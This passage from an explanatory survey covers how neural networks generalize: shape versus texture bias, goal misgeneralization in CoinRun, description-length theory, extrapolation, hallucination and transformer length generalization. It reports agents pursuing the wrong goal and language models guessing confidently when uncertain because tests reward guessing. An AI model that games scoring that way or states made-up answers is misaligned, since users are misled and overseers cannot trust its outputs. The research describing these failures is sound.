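Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025) dispute the original conclusion in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*. They point out that the artificial textures also contained colours and pieces of outline, and covered the background as well as the object, which gave the texture cue a larger area. The human participants answered by clicking on silhouette icons, which may have nudged them towards shape.

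A preference between conflicting cues also differs from reliance on a cue in ordinary images. To measure reliance, Burgert and colleagues removed one kind of information at a time. They smoothed away texture with a filter that mostly preserves edges, disrupted overall shape by shuffling the tiles of a 3-by-3 grid, and disrupted local shape with a 6-by-6 grid. The table gives the share of normal accuracy that remained:

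| | Texture removed | Overall shape disrupted | Local shape disrupted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humans | 97.9% | 96.5% | 76.3% |
| ResNet-50, basic training | 79.5% | 83.2% | 27.6% |
| ResNet-50, modern training | 86.7% | 94.3% | 61.8% |
| CLIP | 94.9% | 95.9% | 75.8% |

On this evidence, the older CNN depended mostly on local shape, and better training greatly reduced that dependence. Networks for medical images relied more on colour, and those for satellite and aerial images relied more on texture.

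Other researchers found further problems with the original test. In *Visual Anagrams Reveal Hidden Differences in Holistic Shape Processing Across Vision Models*, Doshi, Fel and colleagues (2025) removed the conflicting texture from the background only, and the models' scores for shape use rose even though the shapes had not changed. In *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) found that people often disagreed about which texture the original images contained. With clearer images and a different scoring method, ResNet-50's preference for texture fell from 0.77 to 0.49, where 0.5 means no preference.

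The most recent reply partly restores the old claim that CNNs rely more on texture than on shape. Jiang, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Shape and Texture Reliance with Category-Separability-Calibrated Suppression*, argue that shuffling an image's tiles may simply destroy more useful information than smoothing the image does. They estimated how much each alteration reduced the separation between categories, then compared alterations that reduced it by similar amounts. All five CNNs they tested lost more accuracy from blurring, which removes texture, than from bending the image, which distorts shape.

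But blurring also softens outlines. Burgert and colleagues found that it preserved about 66% of shape information, while their edge-preserving filter preserved 80%. Some of the loss that Jiang and colleagues attribute to texture may therefore come from shape. Nobody has settled which cue matters more, but the large effects of training method and subject matter suggest that texture bias is not a fixed property of CNNs.

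### The agent that ran past the coin

In reinforcement learning, a shortcut can change what an agent appears to pursue. CoinRun is a video game in which the agent starts at the left of a level, avoids monsters and other obstacles, and earns a reward for reaching a coin. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained agents on levels where the coin was always at the right-hand end. When they then put the coin in random places, the agents still handled the obstacles well but generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level.

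Langosco and colleagues call this goal misgeneralization, in which the agent keeps its abilities in a new environment but acts as if it were maximizing a different reward. The reward in training was correct, but "get the coin" and "go right" earned the same reward on every training level.

Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023), in *CoinRun*, repeated the experiment and measured how often the agent got the coin. After training on 100,000 levels, it succeeded on 59.13% of 50,000 test levels with random coin positions. A crude policy that only moved or jumped to the right succeeded on 55.50%, because the coin was often in its path. The trained agent's small advantage could come from avoiding monsters and other hazards. In one level, it kept jumping against the right-hand wall with the coin in plain view behind it.

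The rule "go to the wall" would also explain much of this behaviour. To separate the two explanations, Langosco and colleagues made the end wall permeable. In all 114 cases where the agent reached the wall, it passed through and kept moving right. But the critic, a part of the system that estimates future reward during training, gave its highest values just before the wall. Across 950 images, the presence of a coin made no noticeable difference to those values. From the same experience, the part of the system that chooses actions had therefore learned one wrong cue (moving right) and the critic had learned another (the wall).

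A small amount of extra information can resolve the ambiguity. Placing the coin at random in just 2% of training levels greatly improved the agents' behaviour. Armstrong and colleagues instead used a proprietary algorithm to produce two candidate goals from unlabelled images of the new levels. A person chose the right one, and the agent trained further on the system's estimate of the reward for that goal. The agent then got the coin on 71.70% of test levels, a clear improvement but still well short of reliable.

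### The cost of a rule in bits

These cases show networks relying on a simple cue, but not how much data a network would need to switch to a better one. Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026) offer a way to calculate this in *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, using the minimum description length principle, which treats learning as a search for the shortest description of the data.

Suppose two people have the same photographs, but only one has the labels and must send them to the other. The sender could send each yes-or-no label separately, using one bit per label, or could first describe a rule for predicting the labels and then send only the information needed to correct the rule's predictions. If the rule gives the actual label probability $p$, an efficient code needs $-\log_2 p$ bits for that label. This is 1 bit when $p$ is 0.5 and about 0.15 bits when $p$ is 0.9.

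Some of these bits are unavoidable because the labels contain noise. That part is the same for every rule, so it can be left out of the comparison. The remaining cost of a rule $f$ on $N$ examples is

$$C(f) = L(f) + N \cdot D(f)$$

Here $L(f)$ is the number of bits needed to describe the rule, and $D(f)$ is the average number of excess bits per label. $D(f)$ equals the KL divergence between the true label probabilities and the rule's predictions, averaged over inputs. The sender transmits the description once but sends excess bits for every label, so a long, accurate rule shortens the total message only when there are enough labels.

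Take three possible rules for classifying birds, with invented costs. A shortcut based on the background costs 100 bits to describe and 0.3 excess bits per label. A robust rule based on the bird's body costs 1,000 bits and 0.1 per label. A third rule uses every available cue, including marks that reveal which camera took the picture and which birds are common at its location. It costs 5,000 bits to describe but has no excess cost. The totals, in bits, are:

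| Labelled examples | Shortcut | Robust rule | Every cue |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 400 | 1,100 | 5,000 |
| 4,500 | 1,450 | 1,450 | 5,000 |
| 10,000 | 3,100 | 2,000 | 5,000 |
| 40,000 | 12,100 | 5,000 | 5,000 |
| 100,000 | 30,100 | 11,000 | 5,000 |

The switch points come from dividing the difference in description cost by the difference in excess cost per label:

$$N_{\min} = \frac{1000-100}{0.3-0.1} = 4500, \qquad N_{\max} = \frac{5000-1000}{0.1-0} = 40000$$

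The robust rule gives the shortest total description only between 4,500 and 40,000 examples. Marty and colleagues call such a range a robustness window. With fewer examples, there are too few labels to justify describing the bird's body. Once there are more than 40,000, shortening each label's description even slightly saves more in total than describing the camera marks adds.

This is why more data can first help and later harm. The rule that uses every cue is the best possible predictor for the mixture of places in the training data, so the training objective favors it. The rule fails when the camera is new, or when different birds start visiting an old location. Testing on held-out examples from the same mixture would not reveal the problem, because accuracy on them would improve as the rule became less robust.

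A window does not always exist. If the robust rule in this example took more than about 3,367 bits to describe, it would never give the shortest total description. The learner would switch directly from the shortcut to the rule that uses every cue, at about 16,300 examples.

The formula also helps explain the results of Shah and colleagues. When every feature predicts the label perfectly, $D$ is zero for all of them, so the formula favors the simplest one however much data there is. In their noisy version, the simple feature gave no information about the label for 10% of examples, so its $D$ averaged 0.1 bits per label. A banded feature would save a full bit per label compared with guessing, but only 0.1 bits compared with the simple feature. A network could therefore have enough data to learn the banded features on their own, but far too little to switch to them from the simple one.

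### Digits, colours and watermarks

To test the theory, Marty and colleagues adapted Colored MNIST, a dataset of coloured handwritten digits. The task was to say whether a digit was at least 5. Each image came from one of two environments and could contain three kinds of cue:

- The shape of the digit determined the label, except where the researchers deliberately flipped some labels to make shape less reliable.
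- The colour depended on both the label and the environment. In one environment, red meant 5 or more and green meant less than 5. In the other, the colours had the opposite meanings.
- A watermark, a column of black and white pixels at the right edge, revealed the environment. Each environment had its own bank of random patterns, so a network had to memorize the patterns to use them.

The first experiment tested whether networks would learn a simple shortcut, colour, or the robust rule, shape. Three quarters of the images came from one environment, so colour alone gave the right label 75% of the time. Shape always gave the right label, and the images had no watermarks. As the theory predicted, networks with little training data relied mainly on colour, and networks with more data relied on shape.

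In the second experiment, the robust rule, shape, competed with a more complex one. The environments were equally common, so colour alone did not predict the label. The researchers flipped 15% of the labels, which limited shape to at most 85% accuracy. A network that memorized the 100 watermark patterns could identify the environment, use it to interpret the colour and predict every label, including the flipped ones. Reliance on shape peaked at intermediate amounts of data, then fell as the networks learned the watermarks.

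The predictions require a value for $L(f)$, the description cost of each rule. Marty and colleagues estimated it by prequential coding, which measures how quickly a network learns. They first shuffled all the other features, so that only one kind of cue could predict the label. They then trained a network on the examples so far, measured its loss on the next ones, and repeated this with more data. The description cost is the total loss beyond what the final network $f_N$ would have had:

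$$L(f_N) \approx \sum_{i=1}^{N} \left[-\log_2 f_i(y_i \mid x_i) + \log_2 f_N(y_i \mid x_i)\right]$$

where $f_i$ is the network trained on the examples before number $i$. For instance, if the loss falls in a straight line from 1 bit to zero over 500 examples, the rule costs about 250 bits. Training a new network for every example would take too long, so they retrained only at a series of increasing dataset sizes. They estimated the cost per label separately, from the loss on held-out images with all the original cues. They also included partly trained networks as candidates, since a rough idea of a digit's shape is cheaper to describe than a precise one.

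They then varied the reliability of the cues and the number of watermarks. For each setting, they compared the predicted switch point with the dataset size at which shuffling one cue began to hurt accuracy more than shuffling the other. The correlation between predicted and observed switch points was 0.976. Noisier colours made networks switch to shape earlier, and more watermarks made them switch away from shape later.

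This is strong evidence that the formula captures how the cues compete in this setting, but weaker evidence for any general definition of simplicity. The description lengths come from the learning curves of the same kind of network whose behaviour they predict, so a cue that a different architecture learned more slowly would have a longer description length for that architecture.

Marty and colleagues acknowledge other limits. Each of their candidate rules uses a separate set of features, so the theory predicts sudden switches, but the trained networks changed gradually and probably combined cues along the way. Real features are often only partly predictive and hard to separate, and there may be no single dominant one. Retraining also takes a lot of computation, so they experimented only with small images and a simple network with two hidden layers.

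### How pre-training moves the switch points

Marty and colleagues suggest that pre-training on diverse data gives a network some of the structure that a robust rule needs, so the network has less of the rule to learn in fine-tuning. If pre-training shortened the description of the robust rule for birds from 1,000 bits to 300 and changed nothing else, that rule would overtake the shortcut at 1,000 examples instead of 4,500.

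But pre-training can also shorten the description of rules that use misleading cues. Suppose it shortened the description of the rule that uses every cue from 5,000 bits to 1,500. That rule would then overtake the robust one at 12,000 examples instead of 40,000, so extra fine-tuning data from the same places would start to do harm much sooner. The benefit of pre-training therefore depends on which features the model has already learned. The ResNet-50 that relied on backgrounds in Waterbirds was pre-trained, so pre-training does not guarantee a robust rule. Marty and colleagues started all their networks from random weights, so they did not test how pre-training affects the switch points.

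## What models output far from their training data

A network that has learned the right cue can still fail when that cue takes values it never had in training. The training data don't determine the output for those values, so it depends largely on how the network is built. Experiments show two common patterns. Some networks' outputs keep following a straight line however far the input moves from the training data, while others' outputs approach one fixed answer, whatever the input.

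### Straight lines beyond the data

Take a network of ReLU units. Choose a direction $v$ and move away from the origin along it, so that the input is $tv$ with $t$ growing. A unit in the first layer with weights $w$ and offset $b$ outputs

$$\max(0,\; t\,(w\cdot v) + b)$$

For all large enough $t$, the unit either stays constant or grows linearly, depending on the sign of $w \cdot v$. The next layer's inputs then all change linearly, so the same argument applies to that layer and every later one up to the output.

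This only shows that the output becomes straight eventually, perhaps very far away. Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *How Neural Networks Extrapolate*, proved something stronger for very wide two-layer networks, in the setting where the neural tangent kernel describes training. For any step $h > 0$,

$$\frac{f((t+h)v) - f(tv)}{h} \to \beta_v$$

where $\beta_v$ is a fixed slope for that direction, and the remaining difference shrinks in proportion to $1/t$. In experiments with various depths, widths and learning rates, the output straightened almost as soon as it left the training range. Lines fitted to the predictions there had an $R^2$ above 0.99, where 1 is a perfect line.

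Suppose a ReLU network learns $x^2$ from examples between −3 and 3. The curve's slope at 3 is 6, so beyond 3 the network continues roughly along the line $6x - 9$. At $x = 6$ this gives 27 instead of 36, and at $x = 100$ it gives 591 instead of 10,000.

In *Exactness at Inference*, Rocha, Dutra and colleagues (2026) compared this with other activation functions. A network of sigmoid units, which level off in both directions, flattened out near 20 on one side and 23 on the other. GELU, the smooth relative of ReLU, was less predictable. In one test, 14 of the 15 GELU networks grew without limit in both directions, even though a single GELU unit is flat on one side, because fitting a symmetrical curve normally takes some units that grow to the left and others that grow to the right. A network with 64 units returned about 1,100 at $x = 200$, where the right answer is 40,000.

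Straight-line extrapolation is accurate when the true function is also straight outside the training range. For example, a ReLU network trained on both sides of zero recovers $|x|$ and continues it with almost no error. Xu and colleagues prove that the wide networks they study learn a linear function everywhere, given enough training examples in all directions around the origin. When they held one input constant in training, or restricted some inputs to one sign, errors outside the training range were much larger. They connect this with misleading correlations, where the training data also lacks some combinations of features, as in a photo collection that shows camels only in deserts.

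A different activation function helps extrapolation only if it suits the target function. A two-layer network with units that square their input extrapolated a quadratic well, but a four-layer one did not, because stacking these units produces higher powers. The training range also has to include every bend in the target function. A ReLU network can represent a sawtooth with fifty teeth, but if it is trained on only three, it will not produce the other 47.

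### Confidence and agreement without accuracy

Straight lines have an awkward consequence for classifiers, which convert their final scores into probabilities. With two classes and a gap of $g$ between the scores, the probability of the leading class is

$$\frac{1}{1+e^{-g}}$$

In a two-class classifier, a gap of 2 between the logits gives the higher-scoring class a probability of 88%. If the gap grows linearly and reaches 20 farther from the training data, the probability is 99.9999998%, even though the network has no more evidence than before. Matthias Hein and colleagues showed in 2019 that ReLU networks can become arbitrarily confident in this way far from their training data.

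A common safeguard is to train an ensemble of networks with different random starting weights and treat disagreement between them as a warning. Rocha and colleagues tested this on $\sin(x^2+y^2)$, a pattern of rings that get closer together away from the centre. They trained six networks on 1,200 points from a quarter-ring between radii 1 and 2.2, then tested them at radii up to 4. The true values stay between −1 and 1, but the ensemble's error was above 4. The disagreement between the networks was only about a quarter of that error.

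On a simpler target, $1/r^2$, where $r$ is the distance from the centre, disagreement between the members was 9% of the error. All the members were ReLU networks, so they extrapolated in much the same straight line. Training more of them would not have helped much, because the new ones would have had the same bias.

For the same target, Rocha and colleagues built a second ensemble of networks that received only $r$, so their output could not depend on the angle. At unseen angles, the ensemble's error was 0.046, about the same as the 0.049 on familiar inputs. At unseen distances, its error was 4.88, twice that of the ordinary ensemble. The built-in symmetry prevented the error from rising at new angles but did not help at new distances, where the networks still had to fit a curve.

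Distance from the training data does not reliably identify the hard cases either. The ring pattern repeats whenever $x^2+y^2$ increases by $2\pi$, so anyone who knew this could use the training region to find the answers for 56.3% of the distant test points. Those points were, on average, further from the training data than the other 43.7%, so a detector based on distance would tend to reject them first.

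### Many continuations fit the same data

The ensemble's members all produced the same continuation, but infinitely many others would have fitted the data almost as well. Aguilar and colleagues, who showed this with the sine curve, also compared $x^2$ with $4^{x-1}$. The two curves are equal at 1 and 2 and differ by about 7.5% overall between those points. At $x = 10$, $x^2$ is 100 and $4^{x-1}$ is 262,144. An ordinary network trained on noisy examples of $x^2$ between 1 and 2 had an error of 85.1% between 2 and 10.

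Taking logarithms of both input and output turns $x^2$ into a straight line, since $\log x^2 = 2\log x$. An ordinary linear fit to the transformed data had an error of 3.2% outside the training window. Taking the logarithm of the output alone, which suits an exponential, produced an error above 9,999% there. Both fits had small errors inside the window, 1.0% and 3.2%.

The right transformation was not enough by itself. A neural network given the logarithms still had an error of 83.3%, and TabPFN, the pretrained model for tables, had an error of 85.4% because its outputs stayed within the range seen in training. A logarithm brings distant inputs closer to familiar ones but, unlike the sine, does not place them among familiar ones, so the model must still extend the line beyond its training data.

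A few measurements just outside the window can distinguish between the candidates better than many inside it. At $x = 2.5$, the two curves are already at 6.25 and 8, a gap almost nine times the noise in this experiment. Aguilar and colleagues therefore recommend using data from just beyond the edge, when such data exist, to choose between candidates.

### The claim that only exact representations extrapolate

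Rocha and colleagues argue from cases like these that a model generalizes outside its training distribution only if it computes something with the same structure as the process that generated the data. For $x^2$, a program that multiplies $x$ by itself meets this condition, but a chain of short straight segments does not, even if it follows the curve closely between −3 and 3.

By this standard, a system that contains a neural network is not doomed, because what matters is whether a fitted component lies on the route from the input to the quantity in question. The networks that received only $r$ were exact with respect to angle, since the angle never reached the fitted part. The rule also covers systems built from several stages. If stage $k$ adds an error of at most $\varepsilon_k$, and stage $j$ magnifies any error it receives by at most a factor $L_j$, the final error $e_n$ satisfies

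$$e_n \le \sum_{k=1}^{n} \varepsilon_k \prod_{j>k} L_j$$

If each of 20 stages adds an error of 0.0001 and doubles the error from earlier stages, the bound is about 105. The bound is zero if every stage is exact.

As an alternative to fitting, the researchers searched through formulas built from a fixed set of operations. The search recovered $\sin(x^2+y^2)$ from the training points, and the formula matched the true values far from those points to within rounding error. But the researchers had included sine among the operations. When they removed it, the search returned a wrong formula, although the error was detectable from a much poorer fit to the training data. They accept that, in the successful systems they review, a person supplied the structure in advance.

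The paper acknowledges that its claim is not a theorem, and it limits the part about diverging outputs to regression networks with unbounded output and no internal normalization. The claim's main weakness is that its criterion requires agreement that never degrades, so even high accuracy after a shift does not count against it. Someone who needs reasonable predictions slightly beyond the training range needs less than that. In the $x^2$ test, the GELU network stayed fairly close to the curve between 3 and 6, although its output had the wrong shape further out. The argument is persuasive for unlimited distances, but it gives little information about how quickly an inexact model gets worse.

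### Drifting back to a constant

Image classifiers often behave quite differently. Kang, Setlur and colleagues (2023), in *Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably*, found that as images became less like the training data, predictions tended to move towards the optimal constant solution. This is the single prediction that would give the lowest training loss if the network could not see the input:

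$$f^*_{\text{constant}} = \arg\min_{f} \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\mathcal{L}(f, y_i)$$

The input $x_i$ does not appear in the formula, so the solution depends only on the labels and the loss. For a classifier trained with log loss, the solution is the share of each class in the training data. If 70% of the pictures show cats and 30% show dogs, the solution assigns every picture a 70% probability of "cat". With squared error, the solution is the average label. Some regression networks also predict their own uncertainty, and for them the solution is the average label with a high uncertainty that matches the spread of all the labels.

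The main test used eight datasets, seven of images and one of Amazon reviews. The shifts included blurred faces, drawings of objects that the network had seen only in photographs, skin images from other countries and reviews by new users. To measure the size of a shift, Kang and colleagues trained a simple classifier to tell the new data from the training data. Its score ranged from 0.5, when it could not tell them apart, to 1, when it always could. They then used KL divergence or squared distance to measure how far the original network's predictions were from the optimal constant solution. The predictions generally came closer to that solution as the shift score rose. This pattern held across three kinds of loss and with both convolutional networks and transformers.

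Their explanation is that a trained layer's weights respond strongly to a limited set of patterns common in the training data. An unfamiliar image overlaps less with these patterns, so the layer passes on a weaker signal, which shrinks further at each later layer. If each of five layers passed on half the usual signal, only about 3% would be left at the end. The offsets, or bias terms, don't depend on the input, so they keep their full size. When Kang and colleagues calculated what a network would output if the signal at a late layer were zero, the result was close to the optimal constant solution.

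Kang and colleagues also found exceptions. Adversarial images of digits, with pixels altered to make the network fail, were less like the training data but pushed predictions further from the constant. The alterations strengthened the internal signal instead of weakening it. Changes that aren't adversarial can have the same effect. A network that estimated people's ages from photographs drifted towards the constant when the faces were blurred, but predicted higher ages when speckled noise was added. The researchers suspect that it had learned to treat uneven texture as wrinkles, in which case the noise supplied more of the cue it relied on.

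The constant depends on the loss, so a developer can choose a loss whose constant is a safe action. In one experiment, a system earned 1 point for naming an image correctly, lost 4 for a wrong answer and got 0 for abstaining. One version predicted the points for each option and took the best. With ten equally common classes, the average for naming any particular class is

$$0.1 \times 1 + 0.9 \times (-4) = -3.5$$

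so the optimal constant solution favours abstaining. This version abstained more often as the images became noisier. An ordinary classifier, trained to give the probability that each option was best, almost never did, because abstaining was never the best option for any training image. Both scored about the same on familiar images, but the version that predicted points did increasingly better as the shift grew.

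### When to expect each pattern

Rocha and colleagues accept both results and attribute the difference mainly to the type of network. Class probabilities cannot exceed 1, and many modern networks contain normalization layers, which keep the signal within bounds by rescaling it. A regression network with few inputs, an unbounded output and no normalization lacks these limits, so its output diverges.

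This is a reasonable rule of thumb, but normalization cannot be the whole explanation, because Kang and colleagues saw the signal shrink in much the same way in networks without normalization layers. How an input differs from the training data probably matters too. Moving along a ray makes the input values larger, whereas blurring or rotating a photograph changes the pattern but keeps the pixel values in their usual range.

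The same network can in principle produce growing outputs on some unfamiliar inputs and shrinking outputs on others. In a ReLU network without offsets, doubling the input doubles the output, so the output grows linearly along any ray from the origin where it is not zero. The theorem by Kang and colleagues about shrinking signals covers networks of this kind, but it applies only to inputs up to a fixed size. Within that limit, an input with an unfamiliar pattern can still produce a very small output. Neither team directly tested whether the two results fit together this way.

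A small ReLU network that predicts electricity use from temperature will probably extend a straight-line trend during a record heatwave. A photo classifier shown a pencil sketch will more likely drift towards its average answer, unless the sketch strengthens a cue the classifier relies on. Rocha and colleagues consider the drift more dangerous in one respect, because people are less likely to suspect a plausible middling number than an absurd one.

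### What language models fall back on

An ordinarily worded question can still be unfamiliar to a language model if its subject was rare or absent in pre-training. Models often respond to such questions with a hallucination, a plausible but false statement. In *Unfamiliar Finetuning Examples Control How Language Models Hallucinate*, Kang, Wallace and colleagues (2024) traced the form of these answers to the fine-tuning examples that were also unfamiliar to the model.

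Some fine-tuning examples ask about things the base model does not know. It has little to connect the question with the right answer, but it can still lower its loss by learning what answers to such questions generally look like. The best it can do without using the question is

$$P_{\text{unf}} = \arg\min_{P}\sum_{i \in D_{\text{unf}}} \mathcal{L}(P, s_i)$$

where $D_{\text{unf}}$ is the set of unfamiliar examples and $s_i$ is the target answer or reward for example $i$. This is the optimal constant solution again, except that the sum covers only the unfamiliar examples.

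Researchers tested how fine-tuning affects a model's answers to unfamiliar questions, using Llama 2 7B, a small open model from 2023. They first measured how well the base model could answer each question to find out which ones were unfamiliar. They then fine-tuned one copy on multiple-choice questions whose correct answers were spread evenly over A, B, C and D. For another copy, the correct answers to unfamiliar questions were always B or C. On new unfamiliar questions, the first copy spread its probability over all four letters, while the second moved towards an even split between B and C.

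With open trivia questions, they compared three sets of fine-tuning labels:

- With the true answer on every example, the model gave more and more wrong answers as questions became less familiar.
- With "I don't know" on the unfamiliar examples only, it increasingly said "I don't know" instead.
- With the same number of "I don't know" labels scattered over the examples at random, it said "I don't know" about equally often whether or not the question was familiar.

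The random-label control shows that teaching a model the phrase is not enough, and that the model has to see it attached to questions it cannot answer. The remedy is therefore specific to each model, since a question that is unfamiliar to one may be easy for another.

Reinforcement learning gave the same pattern, with the fallback now determined by the rewards. In both versions a correct answer earned 2 points and a wrong one lost 3. Where "I don't know" also lost 3, the model guessed on unfamiliar questions, and where it cost nothing, the model abstained. For a blind guess among four options, the expected reward is

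$$0.25 \times 2 + 0.75 \times (-3) = -1.75$$

which is better than −3 but worse than 0.

Developers often use a second model, called a reward model, to score answers during reinforcement learning, and it too has default responses to unfamiliar inputs. Kang and colleagues found that a reward model tended to approve answers it could not judge if the unfamiliar examples in its training data were all correct, and to reject them if those examples were all false. Excessive approval did more harm than excessive rejection, and reward models designed to avoid it led to more accurate biographies and plot summaries.

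These experiments used one small model and test questions in the same format as the fine-tuning questions. They show that unfamiliar examples can control the fallback, but not how much of the guessing by much larger models comes from such examples.

### Scoring rules that reward guessing

In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) argue that both pre-training and the usual tests favour guessing. They asked the open model DeepSeek-V3 for Adam Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew the date. It gave a different wrong date in each of three attempts.

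Their analysis of pre-training assumes training text without any errors. They use the base model to judge whether a statement is valid, counting it as valid if the model gives it more than a certain probability. The test consists half of true statements and half of random false ones, and $\text{err}_{\text{iiv}}$ is the share that the model misjudges ("iiv" stands for "is it valid"). The share of false statements among those the model generates is then

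$$\text{err} \ge 2\,\text{err}_{\text{iiv}} - \frac{|V|}{|E|} - \delta$$

Here $|V|$ and $|E|$ are the numbers of possible valid and false statements, and $\delta$ measures how badly the model's probabilities are calibrated. For birthdays, there are 364 wrong dates for each right one, so the middle term is tiny. If $\delta$ is also small and the model misjudges a tenth of the test statements, about a fifth of what it generates must be false.

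Birthdays follow no pattern, so a model cannot work out the ones it has not learned. The analysis gives a simple estimate: if 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear there only once, a base model should get at least 20% of birthdays wrong. A model that always said "I don't know" would avoid these errors, but pre-training would penalize it for predicting ordinary text very badly.

Later training could teach a model to abstain, but most tests give one point for a correct answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know". A guess with any chance of being right then improves the expected score. Of two models with the same knowledge, the one that always guesses will rank above the one that admits uncertainty. If a wrong answer instead costs $c$ points, a guess that is right with probability $p$ pays off only when

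$$p - c(1-p) > 0, \quad\text{that is,}\quad p > \frac{c}{1+c}$$

With $c = 1$, guessing raises the expected score when confidence is above 50%, and with $c = 3$, when it is above 75%. Kalai and colleagues therefore want to change how the main tests are scored, since a few separate hallucination tests would not outweigh the main ones.

Some scoring has moved in this direction. Artificial Analysis, a firm that compares AI models, scores its factual knowledge test *AA-Omniscience v1.1* (2026) by subtracting wrong answers from correct ones without penalizing refusals, which corresponds to $c = 1$. The firm's overall index weights accuracy on this test at 10% and avoiding hallucination at 5%, according to its *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*.

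The test also reports a hallucination rate:

$$\frac{\text{incorrect}}{\text{incorrect} + \text{partially correct} + \text{not attempted}}$$

The rate excludes correct answers. A model that gets 60 of 100 questions right, gets 20 wrong and declines 20 has a rate of 50% (20 of 40), although it answered only a fifth of all the questions wrongly. A model that declined every question would have a rate of zero, so the rate means little without the model's accuracy.

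In autumn 2026, two Google models had the lowest rates, Gemini 4 Argon at 4% and Gemini 4 Carbon at 11%. Gemini 4 Carbon also had the highest net score, 54, so its low rate did not come from refusing nearly every question. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 was the most accurate, answering 68% of questions correctly, but its net score was 46. The difference implies that it answered about 22% of questions incorrectly, or roughly 70% of those it failed to get right. The most accurate model was therefore far more likely than Gemini 4 Carbon to guess when it lacked the correct answer.

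Rates can also change quickly between versions. On an earlier set of questions, Artificial Analysis (2026) measured 92% for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and 51% for its successor, GPT-6 Astra, with no loss of accuracy. This drop suggests that guessing depends heavily on how developers train a model and not just on how much it has learned. We can't tell from the scores alone whether the drop comes from the labels on unfamiliar examples, the rewards or something else.

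## How transformers handle longer sequences and new combinations

Nearly all current language models are transformers, a type of network that accepts sequences of many lengths, so a developer can train one on ten-digit sums and then give it twenty-digit ones. Length generalization means staying accurate on inputs longer than any in training. Testing for it shows whether a network has learned a procedure that works at every length or only at the lengths in its training data.

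### Attention and position

A transformer keeps a list of numbers, called a vector, for each token. Its layers update these vectors, mainly through attention, in which each position collects information from others. An attention head at position $n$ gives every position $m$ that it can see a score $a_{nm}$, and the softmax function turns the scores into weights:

$$b_{nm} = \frac{e^{a_{nm}}}{\sum_{m'} e^{a_{nm'}}}$$

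Each attention head in a transformer assigns weights that add up to 1 across positions in the sequence, and returns a weighted average of the information at those positions. The number of layers is fixed, so the network performs the same number of successive steps for each token it produces, however long the input is.

Attention computes a weighted average, which doesn't depend on token order, so most transformers add a position encoding, such as one learned vector for position 1 and another for position 2. If every training example starts at position 1 and ends by position 50, the vector for position 51 is never trained. Researchers usually avoid this trivial cause of failure by starting training examples at random positions in a longer window.

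### Which tasks transfer to longer inputs

Zhou, Bradley and colleagues (2023), in *What Algorithms can Transformers Learn?*, trained transformers from scratch on seven tasks and counted an answer as correct only if every token was correct.

| Task | Result on longer inputs |
|---|---|
| Count from one number to another | Nearly perfect at length 100 after training up to 50 |
| Find the most common symbol | Median accuracy of 50% at length 60 after training up to 10 |
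| Copy a sequence with no repeated symbols | Perfect at length 50 after training up to 40 |
| Sort numbers | Strong at length 50 after training up to 35 |
| Copy a sequence made of two symbols | Failed |
| Add decimal numbers | No better than chance with five or more extra tokens |
| Parity: say whether the number of 1s is even | No better than chance with five or more extra tokens |

The two copying tasks differ in whether symbols repeat. To copy "a c d b", a model that has just written "c" can find the earlier "c" and write the symbol that followed it, which works at any length. In "a b a a b", "a" is sometimes followed by "b" and sometimes by "a", so the model has to keep track of its exact position.

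The training examples also had to vary in length. When all the counting examples had the same length, the model did not generalize to longer ones at all.

### Short programs in a transformer's own language

Zhou and colleagues explain these results with RASP-L, a small programming language in which one transformer layer is enough to carry out any single line of a program. A program can process all tokens in parallel and look up earlier tokens that meet a condition, but it can't contain loops. The only things it can do with positions are compare two of them or step to a neighbouring one, so it can't, for example, halve a position.

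They conjecture that a transformer will probably generalize to longer inputs if a short RASP-L program solves the task at every length and the training data is varied enough to rule out any shorter program that would fail on longer inputs. They found short programs for the first four tasks in the table and none for the last three.

This is a simplicity bias in which simplicity is measured in a language based on the architecture. In one experiment, a transformer had to say whether 20 bits were all 1s, but the last five bits were always 1 in training. If simplicity is measured by polynomial degree, a common choice, the simplest function that fits the training data ignores those five bits. In RASP-L, searching the whole input for a 0 is simpler than leaving part of it out. The trained transformer got every test example right when the 0 was among the last five bits.

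Zhou and colleagues also tested the condition about varied data. In ordinary addition, the first digit of the answer may depend on a carry that passes through every other digit, but random sums rarely have long chains of carries. Even with labels marking matching digits, models trained on random sums failed on longer sums with the longest possible chains. Models succeeded when the training data included chains of every length, or when they wrote the answer backwards, which makes each carry easy to work out from the digit before it.

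One weakness of the conjecture is that failing to find a short program does not prove that none exists. *How Far Can Transformers Reason?* (2024) also questions whether a short program makes a task easy to learn, because a large, randomly initialized transformer mixes many computations and may not find the useful one.

### A formal guarantee and its hidden threshold

In *A Formal Framework for Understanding Length Generalization in Transformers*, Huang, Yang and colleagues (2024) proved a version of the conjecture for an idealized learner. For each length $n$, the learner chooses a transformer that is correct on all inputs up to length $n/2$ and has nearly the lowest possible complexity. The measure of complexity includes the number of layers, the size of the weights and the strength of attention between distant positions.

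Suppose a single procedure solves the task at every length and uses position only in limited ways, such as looking at nearby tokens or telling odd positions from even ones. The complexity limit then leaves the learner with finitely many procedures. Each wrong procedure makes its first mistake at some length, and the learner rejects it once training covers that length. Beyond some threshold $N_0$, only correct procedures remain, so the learner's transformers are correct up to the full length $n$.

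A counting language called C-RASP is a practical way to identify such tasks. Majority, which asks whether a string has more 1s than 0s, has a simple program that counts both and compares the totals. Huang and colleagues proved that parity has no C-RASP program.

They used a different argument to show that the theorem does not cover copying arbitrary strings. Suppose Alice has the first half of an input and Bob has the second. For any task that the theorem covers, Alice can tell Bob everything he needs in about $C \log N$ bits, where $N$ is the length of her half and $C$ does not depend on $N$. But if Bob had to reproduce an arbitrary string of 0s and 1s from Alice's half, she would need to send all $N$ bits, which is more than $C \log N$ once the string is long enough.

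The theory also predicted the results of real training. On 17 sets of strings defined by simple patterns, Huang and colleagues found C-RASP programs for 13 and proved that the other four had none. Transformers trained on lengths up to 50 generalized to lengths of 101 to 150 on the 13 sets with programs and failed on the other four. They failed even at deciding whether the last symbol other than "e" is a "b", which looks trivial.

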